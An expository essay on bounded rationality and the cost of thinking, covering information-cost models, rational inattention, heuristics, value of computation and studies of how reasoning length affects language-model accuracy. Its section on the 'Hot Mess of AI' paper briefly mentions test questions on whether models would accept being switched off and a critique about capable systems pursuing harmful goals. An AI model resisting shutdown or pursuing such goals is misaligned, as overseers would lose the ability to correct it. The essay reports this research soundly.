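A different approach leaves out the details of the machine and charges the agent for the information it uses. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, start from a default policy *p*₀, which gives the probability of each choice *x* if the agent does no thinking. The agent then moves to the policy *p* that maximises

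Σ *p*(*x*) U(*x*) − (1/*β*) Σ *p*(*x*) ln(*p*(*x*) / *p*₀(*x*))

The first sum is expected utility. The second measures how far the agent departs from its default. The logarithm follows from three assumptions: the effort of narrowing down the possibilities depends only on the probability of what remains, a less probable result takes more effort to reach, and the effort of successive steps adds up. Narrowing eight equally likely options to one therefore takes three times as much effort as halving them once.

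The solution is

*p*(*x*) = *p*₀(*x*) e^(*β*U(*x*)) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The parameter *β* represents the agent's capacity. At zero, the agent follows its default, and as *β* grows without limit, the agent always picks the best option. In between, it favours better options without choosing them every time. One bit of information costs about 0.69/*β* units of utility, so doubling *β* halves the price.

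Suppose one of eight boxes contains £100, and by default the agent is equally likely to open any of them. If a bit of information costs £25, the formula multiplies the weight of the prize box by 2^(100/25) = 16. The agent then opens that box with probability 16/(16 + 7), or about 70%. On average, it spends £31 on information and nets £38, compared with £12.50 from guessing. At £50 a bit, it would find the prize 36% of the time and net £23. At £12.50 a bit, it would find the prize 97% of the time and net £63.

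According to Ortega and Braun, a limited agent chooses at random because it samples options, keeps the best so far and stops when its resources run out. An observer can then describe its choices only by probabilities, and *β* plays much the same role as the number of samples. In their example, an agent draws balls numbered from 1 to 10, each draw costs 0.02, and the best number of draws is 35.

An agent that searches until its capacity runs out also avoids an old puzzle about bounded rationality. If it had to calculate the best use of its limited capacity before every decision, it would face a harder problem than an agent with no limits. Because the agent skips this calculation, *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) interprets the model as a random version of satisficing, while *Bounded rational decision-making from elementary computations that reduce uncertainty* (2019) treats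 it as a case of bounded optimality.

The model's weakness is that bits are a poor measure of computing time. *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (2018) argues that bits can stand in for any resource, because processing more information must take more of that resource. But Liu's results hold even with only two possible signals, which carry at most one bit, and extracting that bit can take an impractical amount of computation.

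### What more capacity buys

Instead of a price, the agent may have a fixed budget of information for each decision. To find the prize among the eight boxes with probability *s*, it needs at least

bits = 3 + *s* log₂ *s* + (1 − *s*) log₂((1 − *s*) / 7)

The table compares this with an agent that can only ask yes-or-no questions, such as whether the prize is in the first four boxes, and always gets a true answer.

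| Bits used | Best possible chance of success | Chance after that many yes-or-no questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 0.6 | 50% | |
| 1 | 63% | 25% |
| 2 | 86% | 50% |
| 2.25 | 90% | |
| 3 | 100% | 100% |

In the middle column, each additional bit helps less as the chance of success rises. The first 0.6 bits raise that chance by about 63 percentage points per bit. The gain falls to 24 points per bit between 50% and 90%, and to 13 points per bit between 90% and certainty.

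Returns to well-chosen information can never increase, because an agent can always mix two policies. If it tosses a coin before each decision to choose between the 50% policy and the 90% policy, it will succeed 70% of the time using no more than the average of 0.6 and 2.25 bits, which is about 1.4. The best policy for 70% must need no more bits than this mixture, and it needs only 1.3.

This argument assumes the agent can choose any signal that fits its budget, including unreliable ones. A sensor that identifies the right box 63% of the time provides one bit. A true answer about which half of the boxes contains the prize also provides one bit, but it leaves the agent to guess among four boxes. With yes-or-no questions, each bit doubles the chance of success, so each adds more than the one before until the agent is certain.

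The same assumption explains why a little information can be worthless or valuable. The 55% test gave the investing company 0.007 bits but never changed its decision. Suppose the company instead had an alarm that goes off for one in every 100 bad projects and never for a good one. The alarm provides only about 0.004 bits, but it changes the decision whenever it sounds and adds 0.3 to the company's expected gain. An agent with little capacity does best to use it on information that could change its decision.

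Returns can diminish for costs as well. Baryshnikov and Onaran (2026), in *Efficiency-Complexity Tradeoff and Constrained Percolation*, describe an agent that crosses many layers of an environment and has *b* options at every step, each with a random cost that averages 1. If the costs follow an exponential distribution and the agent finds the cheapest complete path, its average cost per step on a long journey is the solution below 1 of

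*μ* − 1 − ln *μ* = ln *b*

The cost per step is 1 with one option, 0.23 with two, 0.10 with four and 0.05 with eight. Each doubling of the options adds one bit per step to the description of a path, so the first extra bit saves 0.77 per step and the third saves only 0.05. These figures are for an agent that plans ahead. With two options, an agent that simply took the lower-cost one at each step would average 0.5 per step, more than twice the planner's 0.23. But the planner has to find its path among more than a million after 20 steps.

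### Rational inattention

In 2003 the economist Christopher Sims proposed a closely related model, rational inattention, in which people can take in only a limited amount of information and choose what to pay attention to. He used it to explain why prices and spending respond slowly to economic news that anyone could look up.

Sims measures information as the mutual information between the state of the world and the agent's action. The main difference from Ortega and Braun's model is that their default policy is fixed in advance, whereas a rationally inattentive agent in effect chooses a default to suit the situations it expects. Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay showed in 2015 that the solution has the same form as Ortega and Braun's, with the agent's average behaviour in place of *p*₀.

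Suppose the £100 is in the first box half the time and is otherwise equally likely to be in any of the other seven. An agent that by default opens each box with equal probability needs 0.6 bits to find the money half the time. A rationally inattentive agent gets the same result without using any bits by always opening the first box. If a bit costs more than about £36, it will never open any other box. Good habits can therefore make up for limited capacity as long as the environment stays the same. If the prize moved to the other boxes, the agent would keep opening the first one until it noticed the change.

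### Explaining people's errors as good use of limited resources

Psychologists have turned the same idea into a method for studying how people think. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set it out in 2020 under the name resource-rational analysis. As Benthall and Lujan (2026), in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, describe it, the agent's utility function includes the cost of cognitive resources, and the agent chooses its decision rule with both results and costs in mind. A researcher

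1. describes the problem that some mental ability solves,
2. specifies which methods the mind could use and what they cost,
3. works out which method gives the best results net of costs, and
4. compares its predictions with what people do, revising the assumptions if they don't match.

One application is to anchoring, the tendency for people's estimates to stay too close to their first guess. If people improve a guess through small adjustments that each take time, they should stop earlier when time matters more and continue longer when accuracy matters more. Lieder, Griffiths and two colleagues tested this in experiments published in 2018 that varied the penalties for time and error separately. People adjusted less when the penalty for time was higher and more when the penalty for error was higher, whether they made the first guess themselves or the experimenters supplied it.

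Critics object that resource-rational models can fit any behaviour. Ortega and Braun's solution makes it easy to see why. For any set of choice probabilities in which every option has some chance, and any default that also allows them all, setting

U(*x*) = (1/*β*) ln(*p*(*x*) / *p*₀(*x*))

makes those probabilities optimal. A researcher who knows the true utilities can get the same result by adjusting the default. Someone who can choose the goals, the costs or the available methods after seeing the data can make almost any mistake look like a sensible economy.

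The usual reply is that researchers should fix these assumptions using one set of data and test them on another. If a person finds the £100 prize 36% of the time, the eight-box model implies that a bit of information costs them £50. It then predicts a 70% success rate for a £200 prize. A result of 45% would count against the model, unless the researcher changed the price of information to save it. The anchoring experiments were a similarly fair test because they changed the costs and checked whether behaviour moved in the predicted direction. This reply works for individual models that make such predictions, but it doesn't support the general claim that people use their limited resources well, which could still be true if any one model failed.

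### When a simple rule beats optimisation

Resource-rational analysis treats a simple rule as a way to save effort, usually with some loss of accuracy. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues make the stronger claim that simple rules, or heuristics, can be more accurate than methods that use all the available information. In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared methods on 20 problems of judging which of two things scores higher on some measure, such as which of two cities has more people. With a heuristic called "take the best", a person considers one clue at a time, starting with the most reliable, and decides by the first that distinguishes the two. Multiple regression, a standard statistical method, combines all the clues, giving each a weight. Regression was slightly more accurate on the data used to fit it, with 77% correct against 75%, but the heuristic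 was more accurate on new cases, with 71% against 68%.

The best-known test of the claim comes from finance. Investors can use Harry Markowitz's theory of investment to find the mix of assets with the best balance of average return and risk. To do so, they have to estimate every asset's expected return, how much each return varies and how each pair of returns moves together. That takes 350 estimates for 25 assets and 1,325 for 50. The simplest alternative is to put equal amounts in every asset, which requires no estimates.

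In 2009 the economists Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal compared equal weights with 14 optimising models on seven sets of monthly returns. None of the models did consistently better than equal weights. One measure of performance was the Sharpe ratio, the average return above that of a safe investment divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. For a set of US industry sectors, Markowitz's method would have had a monthly ratio of 0.38 if the investor had known the averages and variances of the whole period in advance. With only the data available at each date, it had a ratio of 0.08, compared with 0.19 for equal weights.

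The difference between 0.38 and 0.08 comes from estimation error. Suppose each asset's return has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points a year. After ten years of data, the typical error in its estimated average return is 20/√10, or about 6.3 points. If the assets' true average returns differ by only about 2 points, most of the apparent differences between them are noise. The optimiser puts the most money into the assets whose returns are most overestimated, which is an example of the optimiser's curse. DeMiguel and his colleagues calculated that Markowitz's basic method would need about 3,000 months of data to beat equal weights with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months with 50.

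A more intelligent investor would take the size of these errors into account. With true differences of 2 points and errors of 6.3, the formula for shrinking estimates keeps only one eleventh of each measured difference. If an asset beat the average by 11 points a year over the decade, the investor would expect it to beat the average by only 1 point a year in the future. The investor would therefore stay close to equal weights and depart from them further as evidence accumulated. After 250 years of data, the formula would keep about 70% of each difference.

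Correcting for error is difficult. Several of the 14 models already included some correction, and they did not consistently beat equal weights either. But in 2010 Mark Kritzman, Sébastien Page and David Turkington reported that optimised portfolios beat equal weights when they based expected returns on longer histories or on simple, plausible assumptions. In 2011 Jun Tu and Guofu Zhou found that combining equal weights with optimised ones outperformed equal weights alone in most of the cases they studied.

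The portfolio study is therefore good evidence that more calculation can make a decision worse when the agent treats poor estimates as facts. It is weaker evidence against optimisation in general, because an agent that accounted accurately for its own errors would often choose something close to equal weights. Equal weighting also relies on someone having chosen a sensible list of assets. An investor who knew only the equal-weights rule would put as much money into a fraudulent company on the list as into any other. Many of the assets in the study were portfolios of many shares, so dividing money equally among them carried less risk than dividing it among individual companies.

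## Deciding when to stop thinking

An agent with limited computing capacity has to decide how much of it to use on each choice. In 1991 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed basing this decision on the value of computation. *Learning to select computations* (2017) explains that this is how much one more computation is expected to improve the agent's choice, assuming it continues optimally afterwards, minus the cost of that computation and any that follow. The agent should keep thinking as long as some computation has a positive value. When none does, it should take the action that looks best.

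For a single computation with nothing to follow it,

value of computation = average of the best expected utility after the result − best expected utility now − cost

The net value of a computation is the value of the information it produces minus the value of the time and other resources it uses. A computation can produce useful information just by working out what the agent's existing information implies, without bringing in new facts about the world. I. J. Good, who proved that free evidence never lowers expected utility, proposed in 1968 to use this calculation to control a chess program's search.

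Suppose a driver expects the motorway to take 60 minutes and the back road 62. She isn't sure of the difference, which follows a normal distribution with a mean of 2 minutes and a standard deviation of 10. Without checking, she takes the motorway. If she could settle which road is faster, she would switch whenever the back road turned out to be, and her average saving would be

saving = *σ* φ(*g*/*σ*) − *g* Φ(−*g*/*σ*)

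Here *g* is the expected gap, *σ* is the gap's standard deviation, φ is the height of the standard normal curve, and Φ(−*g*/*σ*) is the probability that the back road is faster. The table gives the saving for several values of *g*, with *σ* still at 10 minutes.

| Expected gap | Chance the back road is faster | Average saving from settling it | Net gain from a one-minute check |
|---|---|---|---|
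| 0 minutes | 50% | 4.0 minutes | 3.0 minutes |
| 2 minutes | 42% | 3.1 minutes | 2.1 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 31% | 2.0 minutes | 1.0 minute |
| 9 minutes | 18% | 1.0 minute | 0 |
| 20 minutes | 2% | 5 seconds | −55 seconds |

With a 2-minute gap, a one-minute check saves well over a minute on average. With a 20-minute gap, it saves only about 5 seconds, so she should drive without checking. Even with a 2-minute gap, the check would save only 10 seconds if the standard deviation were 2 minutes instead of 10, so a close choice isn't always worth thinking about. Thinking helps most when the options look similar but could turn out to be very different.

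### Looking only one step ahead

To calculate the value of a computation exactly, an agent would have to consider every sequence of computations that might follow it. Russell and Wefald simplify this by judging each computation as if it were the last. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) proves that whenever an agent following this short-sighted rule would keep thinking, an agent following the best possible rule would too. The short-sighted rule's only possible mistake about when to stop is therefore stopping too early.

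Suppose a game-playing program has a familiar move that wins 70% of the time and a new move whose win rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. The program can simulate games that start with the new move. One simulated win raises its estimate for that move from 50% to only 67%, so no single simulation can change its choice, and under the short-sighted rule it stops at once. But two wins in a row would raise the estimate to 75%, and the program would switch. This happens a third of the time, so a plan to simulate one game, and a second if the first is a win, adds about 1.7 percentage points to the program's chance of winning. If the time each simulation takes is worth 0.1 points, the plan uses an average of 0.15 points' worth of time, much less than it gains.

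Hay and colleagues also show that, on average, the best rule performs at most as many computations as the value of perfect information divided by the penalty for each one. Knowing the new move's exact win rate would add 4.5 points, so the program should run at most 45 simulations on average.

In a particular case it can be right to run many more simulations. Suppose instead that the familiar move wins half the time, the new one is equally likely to have a win rate of one third or two thirds, and each simulation costs half a point. The program does best to keep simulating the new move until its wins and losses differ by two. Knowing the new move's true win rate would be worth 8.3 points, but in about one in 660 such decisions the simulations will cost more than that in total. Whenever wins and losses are level, the two possible win rates are again equally likely and the earlier costs can't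 be recovered, so another simulation is worth as much as the first one was.

Which option an agent should investigate first depends on its alternatives. In an example from Hay and colleagues, option A is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, option B is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75, and finding out either value subtracts 0.2 from the agent's payoff. The agent should investigate A first, because A might be worth more than B's average of 1. If it also has a third option known to be worth 1, it should investigate B first, because it can take the third option if B turns out to be worth only 0.25.

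The short-sighted rule can still be useful, even though *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* calls its assumption "untenable in general". In that paper, Russell and Wefald's program used the rule to play the board game Othello. It soundly beat a standard search program while examining significantly fewer positions. Both programs judged positions in the same way, so the advantage came from choosing better what to think about.

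### When thinking causes delay

*Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) describes a program that advises doctors about a 75-year-old woman in intensive care who suddenly has trouble breathing. If she is in respiratory failure, she needs a ventilator quickly or her heart may stop. If she isn't, a ventilator could mean a long hospital stay and a risk of pneumonia. The program needs time to calculate the probability of respiratory failure from a large model of the relevant medicine.

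To see how the trade-off works, take these invented utilities:

| | In respiratory failure | Not in respiratory failure |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilator now | 80 | 70 |
| No ventilator | 20 | 100 |

The ventilator is the better choice if the probability of failure is above one third. Suppose the program's rough estimate is 40%. Acting on it means using the ventilator, with an expected utility of 74. The full calculation is equally likely to give 70% or 10%. At 70% the ventilator is worth 77, and at 10% leaving her alone is worth 92, so the average is 84.5. The full calculation would therefore be worth 10.5 if it took no time.

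Now suppose each minute of delay reduces the value of ventilating a patient who needs it by 5. She both needs the ventilator and gets it in 35% of cases, so each minute of delay lowers the expected value by 1.75. The full calculation is worth waiting for if it takes less than six minutes.

Horvitz and colleagues use anytime algorithms, which improve an answer gradually so that the program can stop at any moment and act on what it has. Suppose that after one minute of computing, a delivery company's planner has a route 32 minutes longer than the best one, and each further minute halves the excess. If the van has to wait for the route, the total delay from planning and extra driving is 33 minutes after one minute of planning, 8 after four, 7 after five or six, and 7.5 after seven. The planner should stop after five or six minutes, when another minute of planning saves no more than a minute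 of driving.

### Deciding how long to decide

Deciding whether to think also takes time, and so does deciding whether that decision is worth making. If an agent had to justify every bit of thinking with another calculation first, it could never start thinking.

In many cases the stakes shrink quickly enough to make this harmless. If the driver expects an 8-minute gap, checking saves 1.2 minutes and takes 1 minute, a net gain of 12 seconds, so she should spend less than that working out whether to check. If she expects a gap of 2 minutes or 20, she can see the answer straight away. But this assumes she already has a rough idea of the gap and how uncertain it is, which an agent facing an unfamiliar kind of problem may not have.

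Researchers have proposed several ways around the problem:

- **Fixed rules.** The agent follows a simple policy, such as never spending more than a minute choosing a route, or taking the first option that meets Simon's aspiration level. The rule costs almost nothing to apply but works badly in unusual cases.
- **Learned policies.** *Learning to select computations* treats the control of thinking as a decision problem in its own right. The state is what the agent currently believes, the actions are the computations it could do and the option to stop, and the reward is the quality of the final decision minus the cost of thinking. An agent can learn a good policy from many practice problems and then apply it quickly.
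- **Anytime algorithms.** The agent always has an answer ready, so it only has to compare the next small improvement with the next small delay. It needs to know how quickly answers of this kind usually improve, which it can measure on earlier problems.

*Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (Oh and Gobet, 2025) reviews psychological models of how people might decide when to stop thinking. In one, people learn from experience which way of thinking suits each kind of problem. In another, people keep searching their memory for a name when they strongly feel they know it, because that feeling signals that the search is likely to succeed. When the feeling is weak, they give up.

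These methods all rely on work done mostly in advance and reused for many decisions, but none guarantees the best use of time on a problem unlike any the agent or its designer has met before.

### Why one sample can be enough

In *One and Done?* (2014), the psychologist Edward Vul and three colleagues asked how long people should think if they decide by imagining possible outcomes. Each imagined outcome is a sample, and outcomes come up in proportion to how likely the person thinks they are. Experiments had suggested that people often use only one or a few samples. Vul and his colleagues found that when sampling takes time, making many quick decisions from very few samples can bring the most reward in the long run.

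A simple version of the calculation shows why. An agent repeatedly chooses between two options, of which exactly one is right. Its beliefs about which one range evenly from certainty to complete doubt. It draws an odd number *k* of samples and picks the option that comes up more often. Its chance of being right is then

accuracy = (3*k* + 5) / (4(*k* + 2))

An agent that draws one sample before deciding is right 67% of the time. Three samples raise this to 70%, and unlimited samples raise it to only 75%, because the agent's beliefs are uncertain. If acting on a decision takes as long as drawing ten samples, an agent that draws one sample per decision gets about 13% more answers right per hour than one that draws three. One sample remains the best choice until acting takes about 39 times as long as drawing a sample.

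The benefit of stopping early depends on mistakes doing little harm and on there always being another decision to make. If a wrong answer lost twice as much as a right one gained, an agent that drew one sample would gain nothing on average. If acting took as long as drawing ten samples, the best number of samples per decision would rise to seven.

### Longer reasoning in language models

Reasoning models are language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers measure the length of this reasoning in tokens, the short pieces of text a model produces one at a time, to see how the amount of reasoning affects the answer. The following studies used models from 2024 and 2025, which are much weaker than the best models of late 2026.

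More reasoning often helps a great deal. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) tested two models with 32 billion parameters on 60 problems from AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition. They cut the reasoning off at a set length, and if a model stopped early, they added "Wait" to make it continue. The better model's accuracy rose from 28% with 500 tokens to 54% with 8,000 and 56% with 12,000, then slipped to 55% with 16,000. On a set of hard science questions, its accuracy rose from 41% with 2,000 tokens to 56% with 10,000, then fell to 53% with 16,000.

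Zhou and colleagues also counted how often extra reasoning turned a wrong answer into a right one, and the reverse. In one combinatorics problem, the model had the correct answer, 220, after 4,000 tokens, but then changed it to 198 to correct a supposed overcount. They report that harmful changes outnumber helpful ones after about 2,000 tokens on easy problems and after about 8,000 on the hardest. Accuracy on the easy problems peaks slightly earlier, at around 1,500 tokens.

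The exact thresholds of 2,000 and 8,000 need confirmation, although it is plausible that easy problems need less reasoning than hard ones. The fall from 56% to 55% on the competition problems is only about half a problem out of 60. The counts of changed answers also can't be right as Zhou and colleagues describe them. They report 142 helpful changes and 31 harmful ones after the first 1,000 tokens, a difference of 111. But each problem can have at most one more helpful change than harmful ones, so the difference across 60 problems can't exceed 60.

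Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, give better evidence that longer reasoning can make answers worse. In the simplest of the tasks they designed to show this, they told a model that it had, for example, an apple and an orange, added up to five irrelevant statements about probabilities, and asked how many fruits it had. The correct answer was always two. In one setup, they asked the model to reason more or less. In the other, they let the model decide how long to reason, collected five answers to each question, and compared those reached with shorter reasoning to those reached with longer reasoning.

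Claude Opus 4 answered almost every question correctly with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer. When the irrelevant material was computer code, its accuracy fell to about 80% at the longest requested lengths. OpenAI's o3 was less affected by the statements about probabilities, and with code its accuracy rose when Gema and colleagues asked for more reasoning. With five irrelevant statements, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest, but only when the model set the length itself. Length may not have caused that decline, since a model that has already made a mistake may take longer to finish.

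In their reasoning, the models often considered the simple answer, then returned to the irrelevant details and tried to use them. In a variant that presented the question as a famous paradox, o3 did better with more distractions. Gema and colleagues suggest that o3 mistook the familiar-looking paradox for a hard problem, and that the distractions made the paradox harder to recognise.

Other tasks produced different failures. When models had to predict students' grades, more reasoning led some of them to drop sensible assumptions and rely on features that sounded relevant but weren't. Giving them a few worked examples largely corrected this. Accuracy also fell with longer reasoning on logic puzzles with many interlocking clues, but it stayed high on standard arithmetic tests. Gema and colleagues built their tasks to expose failures, so their results show that longer reasoning can do harm but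 not how often it does so in ordinary use.

### Do models match effort to difficulty?

A system that controlled its thinking well would think more about problems where thinking helps more. Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026), in *Are More Tokens Rational?*, tested this with 3,000 logic puzzles. Each puzzle had 3 to 16 switches and a light that depended on exactly two of them. The model had to find the pair from a record of trials. The models wrote more when there were more switches or more trials. They also changed their method, tending to test one pair after another when there were few switches and more often using each trial to rule out every pair inconsistent with it when there were many.

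The models changed to the more demanding method less often when the rule was that the light came on if exactly one of the two switches was on, or that it came on if both were in the same position. A single trial eliminates fewer pairs under these rules, so the more demanding method helps less. Hu and colleagues conclude that models can learn to use computation sensibly even if their training doesn't explicitly reward them for saving it.

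The change of method is reasonable evidence for this, but the length of the answers isn't, because a model that mechanically worked through everything would also write more about a larger puzzle. And puzzle size explained only a small part of which method a model used.

Developers can also reward economy directly. Oh and Gobet describe a 2024 method by De Sabbata and others that trains a language model to maximise

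reward = ln P(right answer with the reasoning) − ln P(right answer without it) − *γ* × number of tokens

This is close to the value of computation. With *γ* at 0.001, reasoning that raises the chance of a right answer from 20% to 80% is worthwhile if it takes up to about 1,390 tokens, but reasoning that raises it from 90% to 95% is worthwhile only up to 54. Models trained this way wrote less on easier problems and more on harder ones.

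Agents that use tools can waste effort by reading too much. Yin and Feng (2026), in *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?*, simulated 121 software edits. One strategy was to read as much of the project as possible before changing anything. Another was to estimate what the task needed, try the smallest plan, and look further only if the result failed a check. Both strategies completed every edit, but the second cost 85% less. It cost only 16% less than a third strategy that already adjusted how much it read, so the 85% saving mostly reflects how wasteful the first strategy was. Over-reading was milder in a small test with GPT-4o on a real software library. Yin and Feng say they did not measure how any deployed agent behaves.

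### "The Hot Mess of AI"

Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model makes the same mistake every time or a different one on each attempt. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate the two using a standard formula:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers differ from each other. Suppose the right answer is 100. A model that always outputs 90 has a squared bias of 100 and no variance. A model that outputs 90 half the time and 110 the other half has no bias and a variance of 100. Their average squared errors are equal, but averaging 32 answers from the second model would reduce its typical error from 10 to about 1.8, while averaging answers from the first would leave its error at 10.

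Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". They measured it for Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. The tasks included multiple-choice questions, repairs to real software, and questions such as whether the model would accept being switched off.

Error-incoherence was higher on questions that led to longer reasoning or more actions, perhaps partly because those questions were harder. Hägele and colleagues therefore also compared attempts at the same question. The longer half of the attempts had much higher error-incoherence than the shorter half, although both halves were about equally accurate. Asking for more reasoning, however, improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. These results suggest that length is often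 a sign that an attempt is going badly, and that cutting all reasoning short would not make models more consistent.

The effect of model size was mixed. As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, their errors became more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger models made smaller errors, but bias fell faster than variance, so variance made up a larger share of the remaining error.

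In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects to the word "incoherent". The score measures how much of a model's error comes from variance, as a share of the total, so a model with tiny errors can score as very incoherent, while a broken model that always gives the same answer scores as perfectly coherent. The score is therefore a poor guide to whether a highly capable system would pursue a harmful goal effectively. RobertM also argues that larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones in most of the paper's experiments. In Gemma 3, another family of models, error-incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest.

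A member of the research team replied that the word had caused confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The team member also said that some of the writing had overstated what the results meant for AI safety. In their revised summary, Hägele and colleagues report an "inconsistent relationship" between intelligence and error-incoherence, and call the link with length their most robust finding.

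Other critics question how to interpret that link. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* points out that a long argument may make more of the answer choices look plausible than a short one. If so, the questions would make longer attempts vary more, whatever model was answering them. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that a model might lose track of information it read earlier, fail to look for information it needed, or have values that lead it to the wrong choice. It predicts that lost information accounts for most of the effect, and proposes repeating the key facts just before the model decides. Fixing the errors this way would support the prediction, but the post reports no such test.

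The criticisms of the word and of the claims about size seem right. The link between length and inconsistent errors still holds as a description of these models, but its cause is unclear.

### Flawed systems and costly thought

An agent can lose by thinking for longer even if its answers keep getting better. Suppose a right answer to one of the competition problems is worth £1 and 1,000 tokens cost 1p. At the accuracies Zhou and colleagues report, going from 6,000 tokens to 8,000 adds 3.6 percentage points, worth 3.6p, and costs 2p. Going from 8,000 to 12,000 adds 2 points, worth 2p, and costs 4p. The model should therefore stop at 8,000 tokens, although its accuracy is still rising. Any agent whose thinking has a price will reach such a point, however well it thinks.

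When accuracy falls with longer thinking, the explanation is different: the fault is in how the system reasons, as when Claude Opus 4 miscounts two pieces of fruit after long reasoning. By the same argument as Good's theorem, an agent that remembered its earlier answer and knew how far to trust its later reasoning would never do worse on average by thinking longer, if the extra thinking used no time or other resources. Longer thinking also doesn't seem to make such failures inevitable, since o3 improved on the task with computer code and a few examples largely corrected the predictions of grades.

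A fallible agent can't entirely prevent mistakes from building up over many steps, but good checking can greatly reduce the problem, though checking takes more thinking. If each of 100 steps has a 99% chance of being right and one uncorrected mistake ruins the result, an agent that doesn't check its work succeeds only 37% of the time. If it catches and corrects nine mistakes in ten, it succeeds about 90% of the time.

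Even an ideal agent would sometimes spend too long on an easy problem, because finding out that the problem is easy takes time. The sooner the agent can tell, the less extra time it spends.

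## Saving time, money and energy, and paying for thought

Thinking uses resources, but it can also reduce how much an agent needs to carry out its plans. Intelligence can save resources in four ways: by avoiding failed attempts, finding a more efficient plan for the same goal, reusing earlier solutions, and dividing a budget better.

The searcher who noticed the worn keys on the lock avoided failed attempts. If each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, an agent that keeps trying until it succeeds spends *c*/*p* on average. An oil company that pays £1 million per well and strikes oil in one well out of ten spends an average of £10 million per discovery. A geologist who can raise the success rate to 20% saves the company £5 million per discovery. Raising the rate from 50% to 60% would save only about £330,000, so the same ten-point improvement saves more when the success rate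 is low.

Often every plan would reach the goal, and the plans differ only in how much time, money or energy they take. Someone with five shops to visit can visit them in 120 different orders. Any order gets the shopping done, but some involve much more walking than others.

Reusing a solution is worthwhile if the agent meets the same kind of problem often enough. Suppose an accountant spends 20 hours on a template that cuts the time for each tax return from three hours to one. She recovers her time after ten returns. A stored solution saves less the more often it doesn't fit the case. If the template gets one return in 20 wrong, and each mistake takes 15 hours to fix, her average saving falls to 1.25 hours per return and she needs 16 returns to recover her time.

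### Dividing a budget

Under Omohundro's resource balance principle, a system should divide each resource so that the last unit adds equally to expected utility in every use. He applies this to everything from the storage a system gives each memory to the effort it puts into each mathematical theorem.

Suppose a shopkeeper has ten spare hours a week for two tasks. Spending *h* hours on unpaid invoices brings in 30√*h* pounds, and spending *h* hours finding customers brings in 60√*h* pounds.

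| Hours on invoices | Hours on customers | Total earned | Value of more time on invoices | Value of more time on customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | £170 | £5.30 an hour | £21.20 an hour |
| 5 | 5 | £201 | £6.70 an hour | £13.40 an hour |
| 2 | 8 | £212 | £10.60 an hour | £10.60 an hour |

With an even split, a little more time is worth twice as much on customers as on invoices, so she should move some time to customers. She earns the most with two hours on invoices and eight on customers. She could instead use the best split to save time, earning the same £201 as with the even split in nine hours rather than ten.

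The rule assumes that the agent can divide the resource finely and that each task brings diminishing returns. If finding customers earned nothing until she had spent all ten hours on it, and then earned £300, she should spend them all there. A task should also get no time if even its first hour is worth less than the last hour spent elsewhere.

### UPS's delivery routes

A UPS driver in the United States makes about 140 to 160 stops a day, and 150 stops can be ordered in more than 10²⁶² ways. Drivers used to start from a base route and adjust it themselves each day. UPS then developed ORION, a program that calculates an order of stops for each of its 55,000 US drivers.

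Holland, Levis and colleagues (2017), in *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes*, put the cost of developing and deploying ORION at $295 million. By December 2015 it had saved $320 million compared with the routes that drivers chose themselves, and they expected it to save $300–400 million and 100 million miles a year once every driver used it. Holland and colleagues all worked for UPS. The savings are more credible because a group that reported to UPS's chief financial officer and had no stake in the project estimated and verified them, but that group was also part of the company.

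The figures are at least consistent. FreightWaves' *FreightTech 25* reports that ORION cuts six to eight miles a day from a typical route, and that saving one mile per driver per day is worth $50 million a year to UPS. Over 250 working days, 100 million miles comes to about 7.3 miles per driver per day, worth about $364 million a year.

The first version of ORION failed because it treated each day's deliveries as a new problem. Its routes changed from day to day and ignored how workers had loaded the van, so drivers had to hunt for packages. It also scheduled deliveries to businesses near the end of the day, when drivers were due there anyway to collect packages. The maps were often wrong too. The team then limited how far each customer's stop could move from its usual place in the base route. The base route was a stored solution that held a lot of knowledge the program lacked, and the shorter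 routes didn't make up for losing it.

ORION uses a great deal of computation to save drivers' time. During the roughly four hours it takes to load the vans each morning, ORION recalculates every van's route from scratch each minute, so that a route is ready whenever the driver leaves. Holland and colleagues estimate that one wasted minute per driver per day would cost UPS $15 million a year. They admit that some drivers can still beat ORION's routes.

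### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve is a system from Google DeepMind in which language models propose computer programs, automated tests score them, and the best ones become the starting point for further proposals. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports several savings:

- A rule for assigning work to machines recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources.
- A better way to split up large matrix multiplications made one piece of code used to train Gemini, Google's language model, 23% faster. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) gives the baseline as methods that human experts had designed.
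- Gemini's training time fell by 1% as a result.
- Optimising code of this kind now takes days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert work.

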